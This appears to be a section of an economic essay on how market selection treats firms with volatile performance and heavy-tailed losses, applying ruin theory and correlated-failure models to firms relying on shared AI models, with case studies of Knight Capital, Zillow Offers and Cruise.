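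A firm with average growth of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% grows at about 4.5% in the long run (0.05 − 0.01/2). A firm with average growth of 6% and a standard deviation of 20% grows at only about 4% (0.06 − 0.04/2). The second firm would need average growth of 6.5% to match the first.

A simple example illustrates the formula. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. The steadier firm grows by 15% in good years and shrinks by 5% in bad ones, while the riskier firm grows by 26% in good years and shrinks by 14% in bad ones. Over 50 years with 25 of each, the steadier firm becomes 9.1 times as large and the riskier one 7.4 times.

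This is the usual argument that compounding rewards low variance, but it applies to a single firm, and a group of risky firms can behave differently. Imagine 1,000 firms of each kind, all the same size at the start, whose good and bad years are independent. After 50 years, the typical steady firm is larger than the typical risky one, but a few risky firms have had long runs of good years and become enormous. The risky group as a whole has grown to about 18 times its starting size, compared with 11 times for the steady group, and accounts for about 62% of all sales, so selection has rewarded its higher average growth.

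If all firms of the same kind have good and bad years together, their gains and losses don't offset each other. Each group's total then follows the path of a single firm, and the risky group typically ends up with about 45% of sales.

Variance is a greater handicap for a way of working if everyone who adopts it fails at the same time. Firms that rely on the same AI model, or on models that tend to make the same mistakes, are closer to this case than firms whose employees each make their own mistakes. A steadier way of working could outcompete a more variable one even if its average performance is lower.

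The compounding rule also assumes that gains and losses are proportional to a firm's size. This is roughly true of an investment fund, but a minimum standard better describes a law firm that pays out its profits every year and faces an occasional fixed penalty.

### A contest with one winner

Low variance is a disadvantage when only the best of many competitors wins. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, considers one organization competing with N others that all have the same normal distribution of performance. If the organization has that distribution too, its chance of coming first is 1/(N + 1). March then changes the organization's mean and variance to see when its chance is higher.

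Against a single rival, the organization with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances. With more rivals, variance begins to help, and it matters more as their number grows. In the limit of infinitely many rivals, the mean is irrelevant.

This happens because the winning score rises with the number of competitors. The best of 99 typical rivals usually scores around 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and a firm whose scores vary widely reaches that level far more often than one with a slightly better average. The table applies March's model to a contest of 100 firms, in which a typical firm's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

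| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of coming first | Chance of coming last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Better on average and steadier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06% | Almost zero |
| Worse on average and more erratic | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7% | 9.9% |

The better, steadier firm would beat any one typical rival about two times in three, but it would finish first among 100 firms less than once in 1,000 contests. The erratic firm would lose to most individual rivals, yet it would finish first nearly three times as often as a typical firm and last about ten times as often.

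March notes that variance helps an organization that is trying to reach a high position and hurts one that is trying to avoid a low position. When results don't follow a bell curve, the chance of finishing first depends on how often the organization does extremely well, and the chance of finishing last depends on how often it does extremely badly. Variance alone can't distinguish extremely good results from extremely bad ones, and it is even less informative about heavy-tailed losses.

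A new technology can affect a firm's chances of being the best in its industry differently from its chances of being the worst. March expected computers to raise average performance more than reliability in some work, such as scanning for sudden changes in a market. In many other cases, he thought more data and analysis would mainly make decisions more reliable. A firm would then be less likely to be the worst in its industry, but might also be less likely to be the best. An AI system would have this effect if it improved every weak advertisement but made every brilliant one slightly more ordinary.

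March also suggests that several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort in such a contest, even if their average result is lower, because one of them may turn out exceptionally well. But if ten teams ask the same AI model for ideas, they may have fewer than ten independent chances at an exceptional result.

### Stable routines in a changing world

March's paper is also relevant to Hannan and Freeman's claim that reliability depends on stable structures. March distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of existing methods. He argues that organizations tend to neglect exploration because its benefits are less certain and take longer to arrive.

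He illustrates the danger by simulating an organization of 50 members with an official set of beliefs about 30 facts about the world. Members gradually adopt the official beliefs, and the official beliefs change to match those of the members who know more. Eventually everyone agrees, and learning stops because no one has a different belief to learn from.

This does no further harm as long as the world stays the same. But in one version of the simulation, each fact has a 2% chance of reversing each period. The official beliefs become more accurate at first, then steadily less accurate, until they are no better than guesses. If 10% of members leave each period and are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs, the organization keeps a moderate level of knowledge. The newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some of them are right where everybody else is wrong.

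An organization with a very stable structure could produce work of consistently low variance for years while that work became less and less suited to its customers. Hannan and Freeman's argument still holds if customers want much the same thing from one decade to the next, or if attempts to reorganize are even more dangerous than falling behind. Kelly and Amburgey include the second possibility in their diagram of the theory, where attempts to change an organization's core raise its chance of failure.

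In 2002, the sociologist Jesper Sørensen found that companies with strong corporate cultures performed more steadily in stable industries, but that this benefit disappeared in volatile ones. He studied what makes performance reliable and didn't show whether reliable companies survive longer.

### Volatile revenue and business closures

The most direct evidence on survival comes from small businesses in England and Wales. In *The Liability of Volatility and How it Changes Over Time*, Lundmark, Coad and colleagues (2019) followed the bank accounts of 6,578 ventures that started trading in 2004, each for ten years or until it closed.

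Volatility here is the standard deviation of a venture's monthly revenue over a year, divided by its average monthly revenue. A shop that averages £10,000 a month in revenue, with a standard deviation of £8,000, has a volatility of 0.8. Average volatility in the first year was 0.84, so large swings were normal.

Ventures with more volatile revenue were more likely to close the following year. In the published estimates, an increase of 0.6 in volatility, about one standard deviation, was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of closing. The estimates adjust for a venture's size, growth, age, industry, region and use of overdrafts, and for its owners' age, education and business experience.

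The link between volatility and closing was stronger when Lundmark and colleagues looked only at ventures with some revenue in every month of the year, so seasonal businesses don't explain it. Among these ventures, the same increase in volatility went with roughly double the odds of closing. The link also held for both the smaller and the larger ventures.

Larger ventures survive more often, but the estimated effect of size fell by about two-thirds once the model included volatility. Much of the advantage of being larger may therefore come from steadier revenue.

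The bank records also suggest that swings in revenue may harm a firm by using up its reserves. A venture with volatility one standard deviation higher spent almost eight more days a year beyond its agreed overdraft limit. But volatility was much less strongly associated with financial default than with closure. An increase of 0.6 in volatility was associated with only about 10% higher odds of default. Many owners apparently closed a volatile business before it ran out of money, perhaps because a steady job looked more attractive.

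Selection in this study therefore includes owners giving up as well as ruin. An owner who can't plan, sleep or pay employees the same amount each month may give up on a business that could have survived. The business still has to meet a minimum standard, but the owner sets it.

### Survivors did not become steadier

Lundmark and colleagues also separated selection from learning, since the group's average volatility could have fallen either because volatile ventures closed or because the surviving ones became steadier.

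| Ventures and year | Average volatility |
|---|---|
| All 5,523 ventures with a full first year, in year 1 | 0.843 |
| The 1,208 that survived to year 10, in year 1 | 0.732 |
| The same 1,208, in year 10 | 0.703 |

Average volatility fell by 0.140 over the decade. The surviving ventures had been steadier from the start, which accounts for 0.111 of the drop, or 79%. The remaining 0.029 came from changes within those ventures and is small enough to be due to chance.

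This is unusually clear evidence of selection against volatility, but it doesn't support all of Hannan and Freeman's theory. They assumed that an organization's structure becomes more reproducible as it ages, so one might expect its performance to become steadier too. These ventures' revenue showed no sign of becoming steadier over ten years, so a firm with erratic results may not outgrow them.

### Does the evidence isolate variance from the average?

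Lundmark and colleagues only partly separated the effect of volatile revenue from the effect of poor performance. They controlled for the size and growth of revenue but had no measure of profit. Two cafés with the same revenue and the same volatility would look identical in their data, even if one kept 20% of its revenue as profit and the other kept 2%. If cafés with low profits also tend to have erratic sales, some of the apparent effect of volatility is really the effect of low profits.

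The decision to close may also come before the volatility. An owner who has decided to close may accept less and less work over the final year, and the falling revenue produces high volatility. Volatility then appears to predict a closure that the owner had already chosen. Controlling for growth reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Even a measure of profit wouldn't settle whether selection rewards low variance, because volatility can itself lower profits. Lundmark and colleagues mention overtime pay, idle machines, the cost of hiring and firing, and higher interest rates from nervous lenders. Economists often assume that the cost of changing the scale of a business grows with the square of the change. The average cost is then proportional to the average squared change, so a firm with larger swings will earn less on average. A study that compared only firms with equal profits would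 miss this part of the harm from volatility.

Volatile revenue also differs from variable quality. A wedding photographer can take equally good pictures at every wedding and still earn almost nothing in January. An erratic software contractor may have steady revenue for years if clients pay a fixed monthly fee. The study therefore supports the general idea that fluctuating results endanger young firms, but it doesn't show that customers punish uneven work.

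Research on the causes of variable performance has a similar gap. Osiyevskyy, Shirokova and Ritala (2020), in *Exploration and exploitation in crisis environment*, point out that earlier research looked almost entirely at average performance. They combined surveys of firms with financial records from 2014 to 2016 to study variability as well. But their study treats variability as an outcome, so it can't show which firms variability eliminates.

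A better test would measure the quality of individual pieces of work at many firms, record each firm's profits, and then track which firms closed. Companies that process payroll or insurance claims probably have much of this information already.

### Which rule applies to which work

Payroll clients judge the work almost entirely by whether it meets a minimum standard. Employees expect the right amount on the right day, and no client pays extra for anything better. Similarly, a client gains little from an audit that far exceeds the rules, but an audit that misses a fraud can end the relationship and lead to a lawsuit. Firms in these businesses have good reason to prefer slightly lower average quality with less variation, provided the average stays comfortably above the minimum clients will accept.

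Drug discovery is more like March's contest. A company may test thousands of compounds to find one that works, and it loses little on a compound that fails an early laboratory test. Advertising agencies often compete for a contract that only one will get, so an agency whose pitches range from dull to inspired may do better than one whose pitches are always good.

Most firms face more than one of these rules. A drug company that benefits from wild ideas in the laboratory still has to manufacture every pill to the same standard. An advertising agency that pitched against 99 others every month, with the erratic firm's 2.7% chance of winning, would wait about three years on average for a contract and would need enough money to pay its rent until then.

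A producer whose quality varies, such as an AI system that gives a different answer on every run, does much better if somebody can pick its best result before anyone uses it. Suppose a firm asks for ten drafts and keeps the best. The best of ten independent draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the steadier producer in the contest table, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best draft would average about 1.3. For the erratic one, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it would average about 1.8. The erratic producer overtakes the steadier one once the firm asks for at least four drafts.

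Producing ten drafts and choosing the best works only if the firm can recognize the best one. A marketing team can show ten advertisements to a few hundred people and see which they respond to. But in the BCG experiment, graders gave high marks to persuasive advice that named the wrong brand. If the firm can't tell good drafts from bad ones, choosing among ten is no better than taking the first, and an erratic producer is worse than a consistent one.

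The firm also has to choose an output before any of them takes effect, which is easier with advertisements than with refunds that an agent issues on its own. I therefore expect erratic AI systems to spread first among firms that can easily test many outputs and use only one. In payroll and auditing, a system with lower average performance but fewer bad results could win more clients.

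## How firms with heavy-tailed losses fare under selection

Clients can choose the system with fewer bad results only if they can tell which one it is. They mostly judge by past work, where rare disasters seldom appear.

### What a clean record shows

A supplier that causes a disaster in one task per 1,000 has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of completing 500 tasks without one. If a client initially believes that half of all suppliers have this disaster rate and the other half never cause disasters, then seeing a supplier complete 500 tasks without a disaster should lower the client's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to only 38%.

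A clean record does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher rate would produce at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers use this upper limit, known as the rule of three, when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. After 500 clean tasks the limit is 0.6%, six times the true rate in this example.

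*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A law firm that has never had a complaint about an invented citation may have filed none, or may have filed several that nobody looked up.

A firm that relies on performer B from the opening section would learn little from even ten years without a severe error. At 10,000 tasks a year, the 95% upper confidence limit on B's severe error rate would be 3 per 100,000 tasks. At $900,000 each, severe errors could cost up to $27 per task, while all of A's errors together cost $10 per task. The firm would need about 30 years without a severe error to show with 95% confidence that B's errors cost no more than A's.

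The rule of three also assumes that the firm knows how much a disaster costs. Suppose a firm has had 100 losses of various sizes. The chance that the next one is the largest yet is 1 in 101, whatever the distribution. If losses follow an exponential distribution, a new record will typically exceed the old one by about a fifth, but under a power law with a tail index of 1.5, it will be three times as large as the old one on average.

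Until a disaster happens, a firm at risk of rare, severe losses looks as steady as a safe one. It may even win more clients if it saves money on precautions and charges less.

### Capital and the chance of ruin

How long such a firm lasts depends partly on its capital. The standard way to study this is with the Cramér-Lundberg model, which the actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903 to describe insurance companies. A firm starts with capital u and earns a steady income, while losses of random size arrive at random times. The firm is ruined if its capital ever falls below zero. If average losses are at least as large as income, the firm will eventually be ruined, so the interesting case is a firm whose income exceeds its average losses.

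If the tail of the losses is light enough, the chance of ruin falls exponentially with capital u, roughly as e^(−Ru), where R depends on the firm's income and losses. Every extra million dollars cuts the chance by the same factor. Ruin usually requires a run of losses that are somewhat larger or more frequent than normal.

Heavy-tailed losses cause ruin differently, because one enormous loss does nearly all the damage. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls this the principle of a single big jump. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Levy Insurance Risk Processes* (2004) credits Embrechts and Veraverbeke, among others, with estimating the chance of ruin in this case. Their 1982 result rests on the single-big-jump principle.

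This principle leads to a simple formula. Let k be the average number of losses a year, and d the amount by which yearly income exceeds average yearly losses. After t years, the firm has about u + dt. A single loss ruins it if the loss is larger than that, which has a chance of about k × P(L ≥ u + dt) in any one year. Adding this up over all future years gives

chance of ruin ≈ (k/d) × ∫ P(L ≥ x) dx, from x = u to infinity

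*Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives an equivalent formula. If losses follow a power law with tail index a, the integral is proportional to u^(1−a), where u is the firm's capital. Doubling the capital therefore divides the chance of ruin by 2^(a−1), which is only about 1.4 when a is 1.5.

The table compares two firms that each have one loss a year on average. The average loss is $100,000, and each firm earns $200,000 a year to cover losses.

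| Starting capital | Chance of ruin, exponential losses | Chance of ruin, power-law losses with index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.3% | 12% |
| $2 million | 0.002% | 9% |
| $4 million | One in a billion | 6% |

The firm with power-law losses would need about $1.3 billion to be as safe as the other firm is with $1 million. Capital protects it better over a short period than over a long one. Doubling its capital to $2 million divides the chance of a ruinous single loss this year by about 2.8 (2^1.5). But the firm faces that risk every year, and as it saves its profits, the extra million becomes a smaller share of its capital and so helps less.

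When the tail index is 1 or below, average losses are infinite, so in this model ruin is certain whatever a firm's income. Several estimates for banks' operational losses fall in this range, but nobody has measured the index for AI errors.

### Small errors that arrive together

A firm can have a heavy tail of losses even if none of its errors is severe. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (Klinge and Schmeck, 2026) studies modest losses that arrive in clusters, as when one hailstorm damages thousands of insured cars. In its model, losses follow a random clock that sometimes jumps forward, and all the losses from the skipped time arrive at once. The clock runs at normal speed on average, so the clustering doesn't change average losses per year.

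Klinge and Schmeck prove that when losses remain light-tailed, clustering always makes the chance of ruin fall more slowly with capital. If the jumps of the clock follow a power law, the clustered losses do too, even if each original loss was small.

In their example, the clock runs normally for 90% of its time and covers the other 10% in jumps. If the firm with exponential losses from the table has $10 million in capital and the jumps have a tail index of 1.5, their formula gives a chance of ruin of about 0.1%. Without clustering, the chance would be less than one in a billion billion. With clustering, doubling the capital to $20 million would again divide the chance by only 1.4.

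An AI agent that repeats one small tax mistake on every invoice creates a cluster of losses, because the firm has to pay for all the mistakes at once when an audit finds them. Frequent small audits would keep these clusters small, though they would do nothing about a single catastrophic mistake.

### Faster growth against a chance of ruin

Whether heavy-tailed firms disappear from a market depends on how fast they grow before they fail. Suppose that firms run largely by AI grow 3% a quarter faster than their rivals, but each has a 0.5% chance of ruin every quarter, independently of the others. After 20 quarters, about 90% of them survive (0.995^20), and each survivor is 1.8 times its initial size relative to its rivals (1.03^20). The group as a whole is therefore 1.63 times its initial size relative to its rivals. If it began with half the market, it now has 62%.

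The trend reverses when failures remove more than growth adds. With a growth advantage of g and a ruin rate of r, both per quarter, the break-even point is

(1 + g)(1 − r) = 1

For an advantage of 3%, this gives a ruin rate of about 2.9% a quarter.

| Chance of ruin per quarter | Share of AI-run firms surviving 20 quarters | Their combined market share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 62% |
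| 2.5% | 60% | 52% |
| 2.9% | 56% | 50% |
| 5% | 36% | 39% |

At the break-even rate, nearly half of the AI-run firms fail within five years, but as a group they don't decline relative to other firms. A firm with $500,000 of capital that gives B 10,000 tasks a year has about a 2.5% chance of ruin each quarter, so B would spread slowly in this market.

These figures assume that a ruined firm's customers move to the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' size. If the customers blamed AI and moved only to firms that don't use it, the break-even rate would be about 1.5% when each group of firms has half the market. A few well-publicized failures could therefore have a larger effect than the number of failed firms suggests.

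The growth advantage may not last either. If it disappeared after 20 quarters while the 0.5% ruin rate stayed, selection would start to favor the rivals, but it would take another 98 quarters, more than 24 years, to undo the AI-run firms' earlier gains.

Growth can also change the ruin rate. A firm that doubles in size has about twice as many losses a year. If its capital also doubles, the chance that any one loss exceeds that capital falls by a factor of 2^a, where a is the tail index, so the yearly chance of a ruinous loss is multiplied by 2^(1−a). At a tail index of 1.5, the yearly chance falls by about 30%. At an index of 0.7, it rises by about 23%, and the firms that have grown largest under selection are the most likely to fail. This assumes that larger firms take on more work of the same kind. If they also take on bigger contracts, growth is less safe at any index.

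### Firms that fail together

The result changes if all the AI-run firms use the same model. Suppose each quarter there is a 0.5% chance that a defect in the model ruins them all. Averaged over all histories, their combined relative size after 20 quarters is still 1.63. But in 90% of histories no such defect occurs and their market share rises from 50% to 64%, while in the other 10% none of them is left. The chance of escaping a defect drops to one half after about 35 years and keeps falling toward zero.

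Losses average out across firms when their risks are independent, but compound over time when firms share the same risks. Biologists have studied this difference since the 1960s, because a drought that kills every plant of one kind affects evolution differently from accidents that kill plants one by one. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits Lewontin and Cohen (1969) with showing that a type's long-run growth rate is the arithmetic mean of its growth factors if its members' risks are independent. If all members have the same outcome in each period, the rate is the geometric mean, which is lower.

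Most real cases fall between these two. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives a formula that covers them. Let μ be the average success of a type's members, σ² the variance of each member's success, and ρ the correlation between any two members. When two types are equally common, the long-run advantage goes to the one with the higher value of

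μ − ρσ²/2

This is the compounding rule for a single firm when ρ is 1, but only the average matters when ρ is close to zero. The biologist John Gillespie studied a population of N individuals whose luck is independent and found a penalty for variance of only σ²/N. Frank shows that Gillespie's result is a special case of the same theory. If 1,000 firms shared a way of working and their errors were independent, only a thousandth of the variance would count against it.

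The formula assumes small fluctuations, so it is misleading about ruin. In the example, an AI-run firm's size relative to its rivals is multiplied each quarter by 1.03 or, with a 0.5% chance, by zero. The average multiplier is 1.025 and the variance is 0.005, which barely reflects the risk of ruin. Even with ρ at 1, the formula would subtract less than 0.003 and predict that the AI-run firms win. But the geometric mean is zero, since a single zero makes the whole product zero.

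Much therefore depends on whether a shared failure spares anyone. If it ruins a fraction f of the AI-run firms instead of all of them, they still gain on their rivals in the long run as long as

ln(1.03) + 0.005 × ln(1 − f) > 0

This holds for any f below 99.7%. If such failures are rare enough, a few surviving firms can rebuild the AI-run share of the market. But at a failure rate of 2.5% a quarter, f must be below about 69%.

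### Hedging a shared risk

Living things often protect themselves against shared disasters through bet-hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines this as accepting a lower average in return for a higher geometric mean. A desert plant hedges if some of its seeds wait an extra year to sprout, so that fewer sprout in an average year but one drought can't kill them all.

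Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, build on work on bet-hedging, including that of Seger and Brockmann. They simulate a species that can live in two habitats. In the rich habitat, its numbers grow by 20% in two generations out of three on average and shrink by 30% in the rest. In the poor habitat, its numbers shrink by 2% every generation. If the species puts all its offspring in the rich habitat, it grows by 0.27% per generation in the long run. It grows fastest, at 0.35%, if it puts about 15% of them in the poor one.

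An industry could hedge in the same way if some firms kept an older, more expensive method that doesn't depend on AI. But seeds that wait carry the same genes as seeds that sprout, so the plant's lineage benefits from both. A firm that keeps the older method has different owners from its rivals and gets nothing for making the industry safer. Self-interest gives it a reason to hedge only within its own business, for example by keeping staff who can do the most important work without the AI.

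Okabe and colleagues also find that the geometric mean is an imperfect guide to survival over a limited period. Among populations with the same geometric mean, set low enough that they would all eventually die out, those with more variable growth were more likely to last 100 generations. A manager who expects to leave in five years has a similar reason not to rely on the geometric mean. The shared model in the example makes ruin certain eventually, but the manager has a 90% chance of leaving before it happens.

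### Three main providers

In actual use, AI risk is somewhere between independent and fully shared. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Even if those three had equal shares, two deployments picked at random would use the same provider at least 21% of the time, and more often if one provider dominated.

Three providers could be enough if their failures were independent. Suppose each provider serves a third of the AI-run firms and has a 0.5% chance per quarter of a defect that ruins its customers. Suppose also that after each failure, the surviving and new firms again divide evenly among the providers. In the long run, the AI-run firms then gain about 2.4% a quarter on their rivals, slightly less than the 2.5% they would gain if every firm's risk were independent. All three providers would fail in the same quarter only once in 8 million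 quarters on average.

The danger comes from defects the providers share. The tests of models as second opinions found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, and an attacker who discovers a trick that works on one model can try it on the others. Nobody knows how often a ruinous failure at one provider would also occur at the rest, and this matters more than whether there are three providers or six.

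Sharing a provider is also less dangerous when failures are obvious. When a model stops working, firms lose a few days' business and switch to another. A defect can ruin many firms at once only if it causes large losses before anyone notices it.

Firms do have some incentive to avoid the most popular model. Frank describes an advantage that rare types have because success is relative. A type with 90% of a market can gain at most 10 percentage points from good luck but can lose all 90 from bad luck.

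The same effect appears in a firm's choice of model. Suppose the firms that share one model have half the market and a 0.5% chance each quarter of all failing together. A rival using a different model could double in size if they failed. This prospect adds about half a percentage point to the rival's expected growth each quarter, much less than the 3% it gives up by avoiding the shared model. If those firms have 90% of the market, the rival could grow tenfold, and the prospect adds 4.5 points. In theory, a shared model therefore becomes less attractive as more firms use it. But few firms could suddenly serve ten times as many customers, and the rival would have to survive years of slower growth while waiting for a failure that has a 90% chance of not happening within five years.

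### Losses beyond a firm's capital

Under limited liability, a company's owners usually lose no more than they invested. If an AI error costs more than the company can pay, customers, creditors and bystanders bear the excess, and that excess has no effect on which firms survive.

Two AI systems might each cause one disaster per 100,000 tasks, with one system's disasters costing $900,000 each and the other's $90 million. Either disaster would bankrupt a firm with $500,000 of capital, so such firms fail equally often with either system, and selection among them doesn't favor the safer one. After the firm's capital is used up, each of the larger disasters still costs other people more than 200 times as much as each of the smaller ones.

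Selection can even favor the more harmful choice. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the $90 million disaster to $900,000 but cut a firm's growth advantage from 3% a quarter to 2%. Firms without the safeguard would be no more likely to fail, and after 20 quarters a surviving firm without it would be about 22% larger than a surviving firm with it.

Low capital also makes risky work cheaper for owners. B's errors cost $10 per task on average. An owner with $500,000 at stake pays about $6 of that, and one with $100,000 pays about $2. Some owners will be more careful than this suggests, because failure would also end a profitable business. A lender may require a personal guarantee, and courts can punish people directly, as they did with lawyers who filed invented rulings.

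How much of the harm escapes the firm depends strongly on the tail. If losses follow a power law with a minimum of m, and the firm's capital is K, the share of the average loss that falls on others is

(1/a) × (m/K)^(a−1)

The table applies this to a firm with $500,000 and losses that start at $1,000.

| Tail index | Share of the average loss that falls on others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3% |
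| 1.1 | 49% |

At an index of 1 or below, the firm's own average loss is still finite, but the average loss to others is infinite. In reality, the world's wealth limits the loss to others, but its average could still be vastly larger than anything the firm pays. Trout and colleagues warn that in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. No firm would bear more than a fraction of that cost.

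### Buyers and lenders who look ahead

Buyers can judge a supplier before a disaster by asking whether its AI agent can make a $900,000 payment without approval, or delete the backups as well as the database. Restrictions on such actions limit how bad a failure could be, and buyers can check for them even when luck has kept the supplier's record clean. If buyers paid more for these restrictions, careful firms could grow faster than careless ones before anything went wrong. But buyers have little reason to pay for protecting anyone except themselves, so bystanders would be less protected.

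Measuring how often a model fails is harder, because the rarest failures seldom appear in tests. Jones and colleagues point out that tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day.

Buyers could learn more by combining many firms' records. If 100 firms used the same model in the same way and each had completed 500 tasks without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate would fall from 0.6% to 0.006%. Combining records helps much less with a defect that strikes every firm at once. After twenty quarters without such a defect, buyers still couldn't rule out a rate of 13% a quarter at 95% confidence, whether ten firms or 10,000 used the model. This is because all the firms' tasks in a quarter count as only one trial for a shared defect, whereas each task counts as a separate trial for individual errors.

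Lenders have a stronger reason than owners to worry about ruin, since they can lose the whole loan but earn only interest if the firm does well. Even so, a lender who knew the exact risk of ruin would not necessarily stop a risky firm from growing. A firm with a 0.5% chance of ruin each quarter has about a 2% chance over a year. A lender who expected to recover nothing if the firm failed would charge about 2 percentage points of extra interest. If loans funded half the firm's assets, the extra interest would cost it about 1% of its assets a year, compared with a growth advantage of 12.6% a year.

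A lender's foresight would make more difference to firms that rely on B. Their chance of ruin is nearly 10% a year, so they would pay about 10.5 points more in interest. With loans financing half their assets, this would cut their growth advantage from 3% a quarter to roughly 1.7%. Failures would then outweigh that advantage, and B's market share would shrink instead of rising. But the lender would need to know B's true rate of severe errors, and most firms applying for loans would have no such errors on record.

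### Rules that apply before a loss

Regulators can require precautions before any firm has failed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, reports that drug regulators require the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a trial. A regulator who did the same for AI would assume that a supplier that had completed 500 tasks without a disaster might still cause one on up to 0.6% of tasks, until the supplier had shown otherwise.

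This would be hard on new firms. A supplier would need 300,000 clean tasks to bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, which might take a large company a week and a small one 30 years. According to the review, the rule can also make some side effects seem more common than they are. A regulator who relied on the rule alone would keep out some safe firms and might make the market even more dependent on a few large providers.

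Regulators could instead require firms to hold more capital, as they do for banks, though at a tail index of 1.5, doubling a firm's capital divides both its lifetime chance of ruin and the harm to others by only about 1.4. A limit on what an agent can do without human approval, such as the $50,000 spending cap, reduces large losses far more and doesn't require estimating the tail index. Capital is more useful against errors that such a limit can't contain, like a missed court deadline, because it pays for at least part of the damage.

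A rule that applies to every firm also removes the disadvantage of being careful. If the safeguard that slows growth from 3% to 2% a quarter is compulsory, no AI-run firm can become 22% larger than the others by leaving it out. AI-run firms as a group would gain more slowly on their rivals, and firms in countries without the rule would still grow faster.

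## What happened to firms after severe errors by automated systems

Rules meant to prevent losses work only if firms follow them. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring stockbrokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders from reaching the market. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its controls failed.

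### Knight Capital

Knight was a market maker. It offered to buy and sell shares with its own capital and earned the difference between the two prices. Software did most of this trading. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to an old function that Knight had left in the software that sent orders to the market. A change to the code in 2005 had left this function unable to tell when an order was complete. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on August 1 some orders triggered the old function.

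In 45 minutes, Knight's software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each one. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had reported an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had limits on the capital it could put at risk, but its controls couldn't stop orders that took the firm as a whole over those limits.

The loss was about two and a half times Knight Capital Group's 2011 pre-tax profit, which was $187 million according to its *Form 10-K*. Revenue fell from $1.40 billion in 2011 to $736 million in 2012. Most of this drop was probably the trading loss itself, since expenses rose by only $55 million. Without the loss, revenue would have been around $1.2 billion, about 15% lower than the year before.

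The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes Knight as pushed to the edge of bankruptcy. Yet it still had most of its capital. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* put the loss at about 30% of shareholders' equity, the capital that belongs to a firm's owners. Knight, quoted in American Banker's *Knight Capital Group Gets Friendly Capital Infusion*, said the loss led to "a loss of customer and counterparty confidence and liquidity", meaning that customers and trading partners became wary of the firm and it ran short of cash.

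In the usual models of ruin, a firm fails when its capital reaches zero. If a firm like Knight instead fails after losing 30% of its capital, and its losses follow a power law with a tail index of 1.5, any single loss is about six times as likely to ruin it as in those models (0.3^−1.5 ≈ 6).

A group of financial firms rescued Knight with $400 million. A-Team Insight's *Knight Under New Ownership Following ‘Algos Gone Wild’ Debacle* reports that they received about 73% of the company. WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG* describes Knight's subsequent merger with Getco, another market maker and one of its rescuers. The earlier shareholders therefore lost most of the company, but the business continued. The SEC's later penalty of $12 million was less than 3% of the trading loss.

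### Zillow's price forecasts

Knight's software did something nobody had intended, whereas the problem at the property website Zillow was wrong forecasts. Its Zillow Offers arm bought, renovated and resold homes. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow Offers bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The reduction was equal to roughly $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter.

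Zillow's forecasts seem to have been too high for many homes at once. If the errors had been independent and typically $30,000 in either direction, the total error over 9,680 homes would have had a standard deviation of only about $3 million. But Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter, mainly on homes it hadn't yet bought.

The two losses totalled 17% or 18% of Zillow's $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so the company was not close to ruin. It closed Zillow Offers anyway and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that expanding the unit would cause "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". Many owners of small British businesses with volatile revenue also seem to have closed them before the money ran out.

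However, the division that included Zillow Offers was losing money well before the bad quarter, with a pre-tax loss of $254 million in the first nine months of 2020. Zillow could afford to close Zillow Offers because its main business, selling advertising and other services to property businesses, was profitable and growing. A firm that only bought and resold homes would have had no other business to support it.

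### Cruise after its collision

Cruise was a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that regulators suspended Cruise's license to run driverless cars in California, and that the company lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff.

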